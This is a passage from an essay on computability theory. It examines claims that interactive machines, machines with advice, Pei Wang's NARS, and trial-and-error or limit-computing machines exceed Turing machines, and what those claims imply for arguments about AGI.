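The input "play" leads to a different output each time, so a function from single inputs to outputs cannot describe the machine. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner instead describe a machine by all the infinite sequences of input-output pairs it could produce.

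They then compare persistent machines with "amnesic" ones, which begin every round with a blank work tape, and prove that persistent machines are strictly more expressive. The easy half of the proof is that a persistent machine can imitate any amnesic one by wiping its work tape at the start of each round.

For the other half, they use a machine called a latch. It outputs 1 in the first round and, in each later round, the first bit of the previous round's input. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the third round, the latch receives 0 and outputs 0. An amnesic machine starts every round in the same condition, so if it could output 0 after receiving 0 in the third round, it could also do so in the first. But the latch never outputs 0 in the first round, so no amnesic machine behaves like it.

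The theorem is correct, but the latch only has to remember one bit. Both kinds of machine are Turing machines that run repeatedly, and they differ only in whether they keep the contents of their work tape between runs. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner think amnesic machines, which erase the tape, represent the classical view, in which every computation starts with a blank work tape. But that view allows someone to copy the old contents into the next input.

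The word "expressive" also has a special meaning here. *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (Goldin and Wegner, 1998) follows the computer scientist Robin Milner in defining it by what an outside observer can see. Suppose one machine outputs five 1s and then only 0s, and another outputs six 1s and then only 0s. An observer needs six rounds to tell them apart, and with larger numbers the rounds needed can grow without limit. If two amnesic machines differ, the difference appears in the possible exchanges of a single round. Persistent machines therefore allow more distinctions between behaviours, which is different from computing a function that no Turing machine computes.

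### The reply from the whole history

Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Wegner uses "computability" in a very different sense from the classical one, and that interaction machines cannot compute anything classically uncomputable, because each output is a computable function of all the inputs so far.

Suppose a persistent machine with the rule f has received the inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its work tape is blank at the start, so w₀ is the empty string, and the rounds go as follows:

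f(x₁, w₀) = (y₁, w₁)
f(x₂, w₁) = (y₂, w₂)
…
f(xₙ, wₙ₋₁) = (yₙ, wₙ)

An ordinary Turing machine that has the whole list of inputs on its tape can carry out these calculations one after another. There is therefore a computable function g such that yₙ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). For the answering machine, g turns the history "record A, record B, play" into the output AB. (If some round never finishes, the calculation of g doesn't finish either.)

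It follows that no persistent machine can solve the halting problem. If one always answered halting questions correctly, its first round alone would be an ordinary Turing machine that solved the problem. A preparatory conversation wouldn't help, because a programmer could write any fixed conversation into the program.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, make a similar point using the teletypes of Turing's day, which could record every keystroke on paper tape. Suppose people type at a computer throughout its working life, teaching it as they go. Someone then feeds the tape into an identical computer with the same starting program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, even though its whole input was on tape from the start. Engineers have long tested equipment this way.

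Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to turn an ordinary three-tape machine into a persistent one. Wherever the original machine would stop, the modified one returns to its starting state to read more input, keeping the contents of its work tape. The result is still a Turing machine, but it never stops.

### The dispute over the strong Church–Turing thesis

Goldin and Wegner argue against what they call the strong Church–Turing thesis, that Turing machines capture all computation. Wegner traces it to the 1960s, when he thinks theorists came to believe that all computation was mathematical. Goldin and Wegner agree with Copeland that people have mistaken this thesis for the original one. But Copeland objects that some unusual machine might have a basic operation that no clerk could perform, whereas Goldin and Wegner think ordinary computers already refute the strong thesis.

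The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks advocates of interactive models misread the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is only that a Turing machine can simulate any computation, however it happens. Fortnow grants that Turing's original machine does not model interaction. It doesn't model parallel processors, quantum computers or programs that alter themselves either, but it can simulate all of them.

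In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson makes fun of the argument by observing that Turing machines can't toast bread, so someone could propose a revolutionary new model that toasts bread as a basic operation. But a Turing machine connected to a toaster can make toast, and one connected to communication equipment can interact. Aaronson adds that theorists who start from Turing's model have studied interaction for decades, for example in cryptographic protocols.

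Both sides appeal to Turing. Wegner cites oracle machines as evidence that Turing accepted machines more powerful than his own. Cockshott and Michaelson reply that almost the only thing Turing said about the nature of an oracle was that "it cannot be a machine". Turing's 1936 paper mentions choice machines, which pause until someone outside makes a choice for them. Fortnow points out that, in the same paper, Turing explained how an ordinary machine can simulate them by trying every possible sequence of choices.

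Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence is also interactive, since a person holds a typed conversation with the machine. Turing proposed using a digital computer and saw no need for a new kind of machine.

The two sides are partly discussing different claims. If "computation" includes everything a computer does while connected to the world, a definition that covers only a starting input and a final output omits much of it. But if the thesis is about which outputs a program can compute from the inputs it has received, interaction is not a counterexample.

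### What a recording leaves out

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner argue that a machine generally cannot receive its whole stream of inputs in advance, because nobody knows the inputs until the environment generates them during the interaction. Goldin and Wegner add that a machine's outputs affect its later inputs. If the car turns left, its camera records a different street. Replacing the camera with an old videotape of the road would usually make the car drive incorrectly.

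This is a good objection to relying on recordings, because Cockshott and Michaelson's second computer can repeat what the first one did only after the first has done it. But the function g gives an output for every possible history, including those that never happen, so it is not a recording. The car's computer could recalculate g after each new picture, using all the pictures so far, and it would steer exactly as the persistent machine does. Recalculating would get slower as the history grew, so real programs keep a summary in memory instead.

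The camera supplies information. Without it, even a car with an oracle for the halting problem couldn't get home safely, because answers to halting questions don't reveal where the pedestrians are. The example therefore compares a machine that has the necessary data with one that doesn't, and doesn't show what either could compute from the same data.

Cockshott and Michaelson accept a version of this point. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If it receives no input, the information on its disk and in its output, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, can never exceed the chip's contents by more than about one bit. A keyboard or a network connection removes that limit. They think Wegner's distinction has some practical validity insofar as it reflects this difference.

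Goldin and Wegner also argue that an interaction machine has uncountably many possible streams of behaviour, more than there are whole numbers, while a Turing machine's properties are countable. But even the latch has uncountably many streams, one for each infinite sequence of inputs. The variety comes from the environment, so a machine that only copied its input would have just as much.

In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin conclude that interaction machines with many interacting components can accept any set of strings, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. A finite number of ordinary programs exchanging messages couldn't do this without outside help, because a single Turing machine can run them all by taking a step of each in turn. The extra power has to come from something else, such as an infinite number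 of components.

Cockshott and Michaelson find a step of this kind in an earlier paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach, who claim extra power for the π-calculus, a notation for processes that exchange messages. The argument for that claim relies on infinitely many processes existing at once. Any network someone could build is finite, and an ordinary computer can already apply the π-calculus's rules.

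Eberbach has also argued that an evolving population of machines could solve the halting problem if their fitness score were highest when a program halts. Cockshott and Michaelson doubt that anyone could calculate such a score, and calculating it for every program would already solve the halting problem. They think that to really challenge the Church–Turing thesis, someone would have to identify a specific problem that no Turing machine decides, show that the new system decides it, and describe a system that people could build.

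### Advice and unpredictable upgrades

Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann found, more exactly, that interaction needs advice to go beyond Turing machines. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton first studied advice, which is a function f that assigns a string f(n) to each whole number n. A machine that receives an input of length n may also read f(n). All inputs of the same length come with the same advice, so the advice cannot be tailored to a particular input, but f need not be computable.

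Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, show how a small amount of advice can solve a version of the halting problem. The question is whether a program accepts its own text, meaning that it stops and answers "yes" when that text is its input. No Turing machine can answer this for every program. With advice, it works as follows:

1. Consider all the programs of length n that accept their own text. Let the advice f(n) be the text of the one that takes the longest to do so, which we can call N. (If there are none, f(n) is some program that stops at once.)
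2. Given a program M of length n, run M and N side by side, each on its own text.
3. If M stops no later than N, see whether M has accepted.
4. If N stops first, the answer is "no". M would otherwise take longer than N, which is impossible because N is the slowest.

For programs of 1,000 bits, the advice is only 1,000 bits long, while a list of every program's answer would have about 10³⁰¹ entries. Like a busy beaver value, the advice limits how long the machine has to wait. But no program can work out which string to supply.

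Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann apply the idea to computers that people upgrade. They imagine a personal computer that runs forever and exchanges messages with the outside world. Occasionally its owner switches it off, changes the hardware or software, and switches it on again with its data intact. A function γ describes the upgrade at each time t. In general, nobody knows γ in advance, and no program computes it.

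Their mathematical model of this computer is the interactive Turing machine with advice. It never stops, and at every step it reads symbols from its input ports and writes symbols to its output ports. At time t, it can also read the advice string f(n) for any number n up to t. The length of f(n) may grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

These restrictions prevent cheating. If an upgrade could depend on the current input, the owner could install the answer to whatever question the computer was working on. If an upgrade could be any size, it could contain the answers to all future questions.

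Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that the upgraded computer and the interactive machine with advice can do exactly the same things. The interactive machine simulates the computer by keeping a full description of the computer's memory and program on its tape and updating it step by step. When an upgrade is due, it reads the details from its advice. The computer simulates the interactive machine by having its owner install each piece of advice as an upgrade.

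They extend the result to a model of the internet in which computers join and leave, messages arrive after unpredictable delays, and owners upgrade their machines. As long as the network doesn't grow too fast, one interactive machine with advice can simulate the whole network. The advice for each moment lists the computers present, their upgrades and the message delays.

The extra power comes only from the advice. Without it, the argument from the whole history applies, and every output is a computable function of the inputs so far. If f is computable, the machine can calculate f itself and gains nothing from the advice. So interaction can exceed what Turing machines compute only if it includes upgrades that no program could have produced. For the same reason, neither a program that rewrites its own code nor a group of programs that upgrade one another can exceed this limit.

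Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state that their theorem doesn't let anyone solve a given undecidable problem. People can record a computer's upgrades after they happen and describe the whole process as a machine with advice, but they can't choose the upgrades that would answer halting questions. An ordinary Turing machine can do everything that a computer with a limited lifetime ever does.

They nevertheless write that even personal computers can perform computations that no interactive Turing machine without an oracle can. This is true only of a computer that receives upgrades forever, in a pattern that no program generates. Even then, the result may be of little use. For example, a computer that copied an endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, because there are far more sequences than programs, but nobody could use the tosses to solve the halting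 problem.

### Minds and societies as interactive machines

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest that their model also covers a society of intelligent agents that move around, communicate, learn, cooperate and sometimes invent things. If each agent is an interactive Turing machine, and the advice records the births, deaths, meetings and evolutionary changes, then the whole society is equivalent to one interactive machine with advice. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann present this as a possibility in principle and do not claim that anyone will ever simulate the existing world this way.

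This does not support the idea that minds exceed Turing machines, because it starts from the assumption that each agent runs an interactive algorithm. Anything uncomputable about the society would come from its history of accidents and changes. An artificial agent that joined the society would have the same kind of history.

The advice is a record of whatever the model cannot predict. A model of a river or a stock exchange could use a similar record, so the advice also doesn't explain how anyone thinks. Some theoretical neural networks with infinitely precise weights are equivalent to machines with advice too, and their advice is encoded in the digits of the weights.

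Goldin and Wegner apply interaction to AI more directly. Early AI programs often worked from a complete description of a small world, such as the blocks that the robot Shakey rearranged. They argue that this approach could not scale to the real world, and that AI recovered when researchers turned to agents that sense and act as they go. This reasonably explains why robots need sensors, but those agents ran on ordinary digital computers, so their success is evidence that Turing machines with sensors can cope with a changing environment.

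According to Cockshott and Michaelson, Wegner and Eberbach made the stronger claim that robots interact with environments that are uncomputable and more complex than the robots themselves. Even if that is true, a robot can respond to its environment without computing it, as the Watt governor responds to the changing load on a steam engine.

### Needing a new model and computing more

This debate mixes two separate claims: that interaction needs its own model of computation, and that interactive machines compute functions that Turing machines cannot.

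The claim about models is well supported. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner describe two systems that can produce exactly the same sequences of inputs and outputs but still differ in a way that matters to their users. They resemble two drinks machines. After taking a coin, one lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while the other enables only one of the two buttons, without showing which. The possible successful purchases are the same for both machines, but a customer who wants tea would soon notice the difference. Computability theory does not distinguish the machines because it covers only the relation between inputs and outputs.

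Models that compute the same functions of whole numbers can also differ in what they can do with other programs. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Neel Krishnaswami gives the example of an operation that takes two programs and outputs "yes" if either of them does, even if the other runs for ever. A Turing machine that has the text of both programs can alternate between running them, so it never gets stuck on one. In Church's lambda calculus, the operation cannot inspect the programs. It can only call one and wait for it, and that program may never finish.

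Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2013) designed the reactive Turing machine, which can send or receive a symbol at every step. Erkens prefers it to the persistent machine, which hides everything that happens within a round. The reactive machine combines computability with the theory of communicating processes. *When Turing Meets Milner*, in ERCIM News, illustrates this combination with an autopilot that has to react to changing weather. A reactive machine can simulate any system of states and interactions if a program can always list the system's possible next steps. The model thus gives interaction its own standard of computability without exceeding the power of Turing machines.

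The environment may also need a model. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) proposes such a model and uses it to define a new kind of machine for interactive computation. Aaronson agrees that Turing machines don't satisfactorily capture some fundamental aspects of computation, and objects only to presenting this as a refutation of the Church–Turing thesis. Aaron Sloman and Pei Wang go further and argue that the Turing machine is the wrong description of intelligence, regardless of what it can compute.

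Interaction alone does not enable a machine to compute uncomputable functions. A machine could do so only if it received something uncomputable from outside, through an oracle, advice or the environment. Nobody has identified such a source in people's surroundings. If one existed, people would receive its signals through their senses, and a computer with suitable instruments could receive them too. An argument against AGI would therefore also have to show that people can use those signals in a way that a computer cannot.

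## The argument that Turing machines are the wrong description of intelligence

Some critics deny that the theory of Turing machines explains intelligence, but do not want a more powerful machine. The computer scientist Pei Wang runs his AI system on an ordinary computer, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman thinks that computers have a great deal to do with minds. If these critics are right, the theorems about undecidable problems could be true of every AI system, and we could still learn almost nothing about AGI from them.

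### Machines that control and machines that calculate

Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, traces computers back to two much older kinds of machine. One kind, which included clocks, steam engine governors and weaving machines, controlled physical processes. The other performed abstract operations, such as calculations with numbers. Neither line of development needed Turing's theory. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a programmable calculating engine a century before Turing's paper. *We should only look for the Computational Mind...* (Petters and Jung, 2024) summarises Sloman's history.

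Sloman compares computers with brains using several distinctions that software engineers make all the time, most of which have nothing to do with Turing machines. Copeland might object that storing a program in memory was Turing's idea, but even if engineers got that idea from him, it doesn't follow that Turing's theory explains minds.

| Distinction | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Energy and information | Steam drives a loom, but punched cards determine the pattern |
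| Ballistic and online control | A thrown ball's path depends on the throw, but a driver keeps correcting a car's path |
| Internal and external operations | Changing a stored number, or moving an arm |
| Kinds of autonomy | Carrying out an order, or forming a goal |
| Kinds of self-awareness | Monitoring battery charge, or monitoring one's own reasoning |

Sloman (1996) argues in *Beyond Turing Equivalence* that Turing's notion of computation is too general to explain minds. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are abstract structures rather than processes. For example, a book could list every step of a Turing machine's calculation, but no step in the book would cause the next one.

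Sloman would start instead from a system's architecture. He looks for parts that can vary independently, affect one another and play different causal roles, including roles like those of beliefs and desires. In a thermostat, a very simple case, the temperature reading is a little like a belief because it changes to match the room, and the setting is a little like a desire because the heating changes the room to match it.

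The objection to generality seems right. A payroll program is also equivalent to some Turing machine, so learning that a mind is equivalent to one would not distinguish it from a payroll program. But Sloman gives no reason here to think that a mind computes more than a Turing machine can. He leaves open whether some useful mechanisms are non-computational.

### Solving problems case by case

Wang defines intelligence as adapting while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has a fixed capacity and must respond in time to tasks that can arrive at any moment and concern anything its language can express. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that resources are unlimited.

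Computer scientists usually treat a problem as a whole class of cases. The sorting problem, for instance, covers every possible list. A person solves it by finding an algorithm, and a computer then applies the algorithm to a particular list such as 3, 2, 4, 1. Wang (2008), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, points out that people in everyday life usually have only the particular list. They can sort it without a method that works for every list.

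Wang uses the term "case-by-case problem solving" for what a system does when it has no suitable algorithm, whether because none exists, nobody has found one, or the known ones take too long. The system uses whatever relevant knowledge it can find in the time available, and its answer may be good but not the best possible.

### Do birds swim?

Wang's system is called NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It stores statements such as "a robin is a bird" together with two numbers that summarise the evidence. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in favour, then

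frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + 1).

A statement that has passed three tests out of four has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.80. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so new evidence can always change both values.

One of the examples in a file from SWI-Prolog's *Pack narsese* starts with two questions, whether birds swim and whether swimmers are birds. NARS has no relevant information at first, so the questions wait in its memory. The user then enters that swans are birds and swim, that gulls are birds and swim, and that crows are birds and do not swim. The table shows how the answers change if each kind of bird counts as one full piece of evidence. (NARS gives inferred evidence less weight, so its actual confidence values are lower.)

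| Latest information | "Birds swim": frequency, confidence | "Swimmers are birds": frequency, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swans | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| Gulls | 1.00, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.67 |
| Crows | 0.67, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.67 |

Crows count against the claim that birds swim. They have no bearing on whether swimmers are birds, because they aren't swimmers.

A short program could do these sums in the same way every time. NARS differs in how it selects the evidence. It repeats the following cycle:

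1. Pick a concept, such as "bird", at random, with a higher chance for concepts that have a higher priority.
2. Pick a task and a belief from that concept in the same way. A task may be a question or a new piece of information.
3. Apply an inference rule that fits the two.
4. Raise or lower the priorities according to how useful the result was. If the result is the best answer so far to a user's question, report it.
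5. Add the result to memory as a new task, along with any new input.

When the memory is full, NARS discards the items with the lowest priority.

Wang's *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* describes dividing processing time among tasks in proportion to their priorities. A question with priority 0.4 gets all of the time if it is the only task, but only a third if there is another task with priority 0.8. Priorities also fade, so a task with initial priority u and durability d has priority u × dᵗ after t periods, and its expected total share of time is proportional to −u / ln d. If two tasks start with priority 1, one with durability 0.4 and the other with 0.8, they get equal time at first. After three periods the second gets eight times as much, and in total it gets about four times as much.

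The same question can therefore get different answers. If NARS is idle when someone asks whether birds swim, it will probably consider the swans, the gulls and the crows. If it is busy, it may use only the swans and gulls before switching to more urgent tasks, so its last answer has a frequency of 1. If someone asks again later, the answer may come sooner because earlier results are still in memory.

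NARS can also hold contradictory information. In another example from the same file, the user enters both that Java is coffee and that Java is not coffee. NARS then treats it as uncertain whether Java is coffee, but does not draw arbitrary conclusions about tea. Lucas argued that people cannot be inconsistent machines, because such a machine could prove anything. NARS is a counterexample, since its rules do not let every conclusion follow from a contradiction.

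### In what sense NARS is not a Turing machine

In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang writes that NARS is not "a Turing machine in its problem-solving process", even though it runs on an ordinary computer. The claim depends on what counts as input and output. Wang compares NARS with a sorting program on three scales.

| Scale | Input and output | NARS | Sorting program |
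|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Memory before and after | Computation | Computation |
| One task | A question and its answer | Not computation | Computation |
| Whole life | Everything received and everything reported | Computation | Computation |

Wang uses "computation" to mean a process that goes from a fixed initial state to a final state and always gives the same output for the same input. NARS can receive a question in any state, and none of its answers is final.

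Penrose argued that if a rule governs how an algorithm changes, the rule and the algorithm together make one larger algorithm. Wang replies that an algorithm is always an algorithm *for* some problem. A learning system follows an algorithm for learning, which is not an algorithm for the problem it is learning to solve. One could still say that NARS follows a new algorithm every time it answers a question, but Wang responds that nobody could write down such an "algorithm" until afterwards, and that it might never apply again.

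This is a reasonable way to use the word, but Penrose's larger algorithm still exists. Let M be the contents of NARS's memory and r the random numbers it uses to pick items. A single computable rule F then covers every step:

F(new input, M, r) = (output, new M).

This is essentially the rule for a persistent Turing machine with random numbers added, so the reply based on the whole history applies here too. Every answer NARS gives is a computable function of the random numbers and everything it has received so far.

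The random numbers do not let NARS decide an undecidable problem either. Suppose a program that tosses coins gives the right yes-or-no answer to every question with a probability above one half. A program without coins could try all sequences of tosses, shorter ones first, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer. Once one answer's total passed one half, that answer would be the right one.

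When Wang writes that a system like this can solve problems that are not computable, he means that it can find satisfactory answers for some cases. He calls this a weaker kind of problem solving than having an algorithm. People do the same when they work out whether one particular program stops.

Changing answers are not enough to make a system intelligent. A program that reports how many times someone has asked it a question gives a different answer each time, so it isn't computing on the middle scale either. Wang accepts that many earlier AI systems were non-algorithmic in his sense.

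It is also unclear whether AGI needs to work as NARS does. Wang considers a method algorithmic if it first learns an algorithm and then applies it. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training seems to fit that description, yet agents built on such models already complete many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A language model could also be said to work case by case, since it has no separate algorithm for each kind of project, but then case-by-case problem solving doesn't require the special design of NARS.

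The evidence from NARS itself is limited. Wang says that its potential is hard to evaluate because its abilities depend on its experience as well as its design. His course notes, *Memory and Control*, describe the part that allocates time and memory as less mature than the logic. NARS shows that an ordinary computer can run such a system. That is enough for Wang's argument about Turing machines, but the examples about birds and coffee fall far short of general intelligence.

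Wang also holds that the theory of computational complexity does not apply to the middle scale, because the amount of computation spent on a question is not fixed. NARS gradually lowers the priority of a question that takes too long, so it never gets stuck on one. This is sensible for an agent with other tasks, but it leaves the hard question unanswered.

### Behaviour that a function leaves out

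Petters and Jung accept the Church–Turing thesis and do not believe that any machine hypercomputes. They object to the conclusion that all programming languages are equivalent. The languages can all compute the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, but Petters and Jung think that an explanation of a mind must include observable behaviour that such functions leave out.

A computer needs a clock, for example, to tell a double-click from two slow clicks, because both are the same sequence of inputs. Timing matters for output as well. Two programs may compute the same function, one in a tenth of a second and the other in a week, but only the first could hold a conversation.

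Besides real time, Petters and Jung list six other features that a plain input-output function lacks: interaction, several processes at once, processes that never end, richer input such as signals from sensors, true randomness and self-reflection. In psychology, they contrast a model that receives pictures in shuffled order with one whose actions affect its later input. The first model's responses have no effect on what it receives, so it cannot be used to study how people learn from the consequences of their responses.

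Putnam proposed that mental states are states of a Turing machine. According to Petters and Jung, one reason the theory lost support was that a Turing machine is in only one state at a time. A person can be hungry, believe that it is raining and remember a telephone number at once. A Turing machine can represent all of this on its tape, much as a computer with one processor keeps many unfinished programs in memory. But hunger and belief then correspond to information on the tape rather than to the single state in the machine's table of rules, so a psychologist has to describe how that information is organised, which is close to Sloman's point about architecture.

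Some items on the list are less of a problem for Turing machines than Petters and Jung suggest. Turing's own first example was a machine that prints forever. Petters and Jung also write that a Turing machine cannot self-reflect, and give the example of a function that can tell whether it was called with 7 or with 3 + 4. A Turing machine can easily do this if the expression is on its tape. Turing's universal machine works by reading the code of other machines, and it can also read its own.

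Petters and Jung's case is stronger for processes that run at the same time. Computer scientists have invented several formal languages for systems that exchange messages, and Petters and Jung point out that no counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis makes them all equally expressive. Real-time response also supports their case. If every click came with a time stamp, a Turing machine could recognise a double-click from the list of time stamps. But the theory measures time in steps rather than seconds, so it doesn't determine whether the machine would respond in time.

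### Whether these are only differences of level

In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, the mathematician Richard Elwes (2012) gives a standard reply to arguments from the variety of computing systems. He argues that computability is a robust notion, and that people overlook this when they suggest that brains might have different abilities from laptops because neural networks, self-modifying programs and ordinary programs are so different. On this view, NARS and a sorting program differ only in how we describe them, and describing NARS differently adds no computing power.

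Wang and Petters and Jung agree with the reply about computing power. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang grants that the main ways of formalising an information system are equally powerful in principle, but differ in how easily and naturally they fit a particular problem. However, all three deny that the Turing machine is the right description of intelligence, and the reply doesn't show that it is.

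Petters and Jung compare the Church–Turing thesis to a rule that clay, concrete and stone bricks are all equally good for building. An architect could not use such a rule to design an arch or decide where to put the windows. But bricks also limit what an architect can build, because no design can make a wall bear a load that crushes its bricks. Similarly, a limit on what a computer can output from its inputs applies to every system that runs on it, whatever the right description of that system is.

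The formalism therefore limits any AGI that runs on an ordinary computer. But the same limit applies to a payroll program, and to people unless they can do something uncomputable. Wang holds that the limits NARS has from its finite knowledge and resources are not evidence that a mind can do something a machine cannot.

Computers follow algorithms, but the formalism does not imply that they cannot be flexible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programmers have to list all the alternatives explicitly, while people solve riddles and recognise distorted patterns without such a list. Wang's distinction between scales answers Dreyfus well, because a system can follow an algorithm at every step without having an algorithm for solving riddles.

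Wang's argument does not answer Lucas, Penrose or Bringsjord. Wang remarks that nobody seems to have argued that human behaviour is non-algorithmic over a whole life, given the same starting state and the same experience. But all three deny that any Turing machine could match a mind, including one that takes a lifetime of experience as its input. Wang separately objects to the Gödelian argument on the grounds that a system that can revise all its beliefs has no fixed axioms for Gödel's theorem to apply to.

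## Trial-and-error machines and the uncomputable ideal agent AIXI

NARS never marks an answer as final, because new evidence may always change it. Long before NARS, logicians had studied machines that take back their answers and shown that such machines can, in a special sense, solve problems that no Turing machine can decide. The idea appeared in two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what becomes solvable if a machine may change its answer any finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell when it has finished. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) described an endless sequence of guesses that, from some point on, are all correct and all the same.

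### Answers without a signal

The halting problem needs only one change of answer. Syropoulos, in *Early Hypercomputers*, quotes a procedure from the computer scientist Peter Kugel, which goes as follows:

1. Given a program and an input, output "never halts".
2. Run the program on that input.
3. If it halts, change the answer to "halts".

The last answer is correct whether or not the program halts. If the program halts after a million steps, the answer is wrong until then and correct from then on. If it never halts, the first answer is correct and never changes.

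In general, a function g is limit computable if there is a program that computes a guess f(x, t) for every input x and time t, and

lim f(x, t) = g(x) as t → ∞.

For yes-or-no answers and whole numbers, this means that for each x there is a time T after which the guess is always g(x). The machine gives no signal when it reaches T, and no program can calculate a time by which the guess is sure to have settled. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by ordinary computation, by running Kugel's procedure until that time and reading off the answer.

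A trial-and-error machine can guess the busy beaver value S(5) by running all the five-state machines side by side and reporting the longest run of any that has stopped so far. The guess eventually reaches the right value and stays there, but the machine never signals that it is final. People knew the right number for 35 years before anyone proved that no five-state machine that stops runs longer.

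Some problems require the machine to change its answer more than once. To decide whether exactly one of two programs halts, the machine starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one of them halts, and goes back to "no" if the other does too. Putnam proved that a fixed number of changes is always enough for exactly those problems that can be built from halting questions using "and", "or" and "not".

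With no fixed limit on how often they change their answer, trial-and-error machines decide exactly the problems in both Σ₂ and Π₂. One half of the proof constructs a machine for any such problem. A "yes" has a witness, a number m that passes a certain check against every n, and a "no" has a witness of the same form with a different check. The machine puts the candidate witnesses for both answers into one queue and tests them against more and more values of n. Its current answer is the one supported by the first candidate that has not yet failed. Every false candidate eventually fails and true ones never do, so the machine settles on a true witness and the right answer.

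Trial-and-error machines cannot decide whether a program halts on every input, a question that is in Π₂ but not in Σ₂. A machine might output "yes" each time the program finishes another input and "no" while waiting for the next. If the program halts on every input, the output keeps changing forever.

Two limits would be enough to determine whether a program halts on all inputs. For each m, a trial-and-error machine can settle on whether the program halts on its first m inputs. If the settled answer is "yes" for every m, the program halts on all inputs. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating the limit reaches every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. But the outer limit is taken over the final answers of the inner one, and nobody watching the machine knows which answers are final.

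### Kugel's trial-and-error mind

Kugel thinks the human mind works by trial and error. For example, someone who has seen only white swans may theorize that all swans are white, and will drop the theory on seeing a black one. Syropoulos describes how Kugel turned this idea into a four-part model of the mind, with each part at its own level of difficulty.

| Part | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Input processor | Classifies what the senses deliver | Π₁ |
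| Central processor | Works out what to do about it | Trial and error with a fixed number of changes |
| Output processor | Turns the result into action | Σ₂ |
| Program selector | Chooses the right program for the situation | Π₂ |

The levels come from analogies with known problems. For example, Kugel reasons that a selector must reject programs that fail to halt on some input, and that identifying the good ones takes a Π₂ filter, which would be more than a trial-and-error machine can do.

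The evidence for the model seems thin. People do revise their theories, but computing a function in the limit requires the guesses to settle on the right answer for every possible input, and the swan example doesn't suggest that people's guesses always would. People also don't reliably reject programs that get stuck, since they sometimes have to restart a computer because of one. Syropoulos objects that it is hard to see why being able to solve the halting problem would make a machine able to feel angry or fall in love. This objection matters for a theory of the whole mind, but less for AGI.

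*Report on Goedel's theorem and cognitive science* (1989), a referee's report on one of Kugel's papers from the archived files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is blunter. It recommends rejecting the paper because the distinction between computable and computable in the limit "isn't novel or very significant". The referee adds that, given reasonable axioms for arithmetic, one can easily make up a sentence that a machine will eventually reject, but not within the billion steps Kugel had mentioned. This is a good objection to any version of the theory that lets people stop guessing, because a procedure that guesses for a billion steps and then gives its latest answer is an ordinary computation and is wrong about some cases.

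### An ordinary machine doing the work

Mark Burgin's inductive Turing machine has separate tapes for input, work and output. Its result is whatever string is on the output tape once that tape stops changing, whether or not the machine stops. Burgin compared this to sending an email, which is a finished result even though the sender carries on functioning. But sending an email signals that the text is final, and an inductive machine gives no such signal.

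A simple inductive machine is an ordinary Turing machine with a different rule for reading its output. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and his colleague Arto Mutanen proposed a similar machine with a second tape for recording results. If the machine may erase results, so that a reader cannot rely on what is already on the tape, it can compute functions that no Turing machine computes in the usual sense. Otherwise, it is only as powerful as an ordinary Turing machine.

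Burgin also designed machines with a structured memory, in which the connections between cells can follow any pattern. If a program can compute the pattern, the structure adds no computing power. But the pattern may come from another inductive machine, whose own memory depends on a further one. With enough layers, such machines can decide every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy. The objection that an ordinary machine does all the computing doesn't apply to these, but they have a worse problem, which is that someone would have to connect the memory cells according to another machine's answers, with no way to tell when those answers are final.

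If minds are trial-and-error machines of the simple kind, that is no obstacle to AGI, because an ordinary computer can make the same guesses in the same order and take them back at the same points. Kugel agrees, arguing in *You Don’t Need a Hypercomputer to Evaluate an Uncomputable Function* that computers could do some things that only minds do well today if we let them go beyond computing in the strict sense, as he believes minds do.

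### Learning a program from examples

Gold then applied the idea to learning. A learner sees the values of an unknown function one at a time and proposes a program for the function after each one. It succeeds if, after finitely many mistakes, it always proposes a correct program. In 1967 Gold proved that no program can learn every computable function this way.

One way to see why is to show the learner a function whose values are all 0 until the learner proposes a program that predicts another 0. The next value is then 1, the values return to 0, and the process repeats. A program can carry out all these steps by running the learner, so the resulting function is computable, but the learner keeps proposing wrong programs forever.

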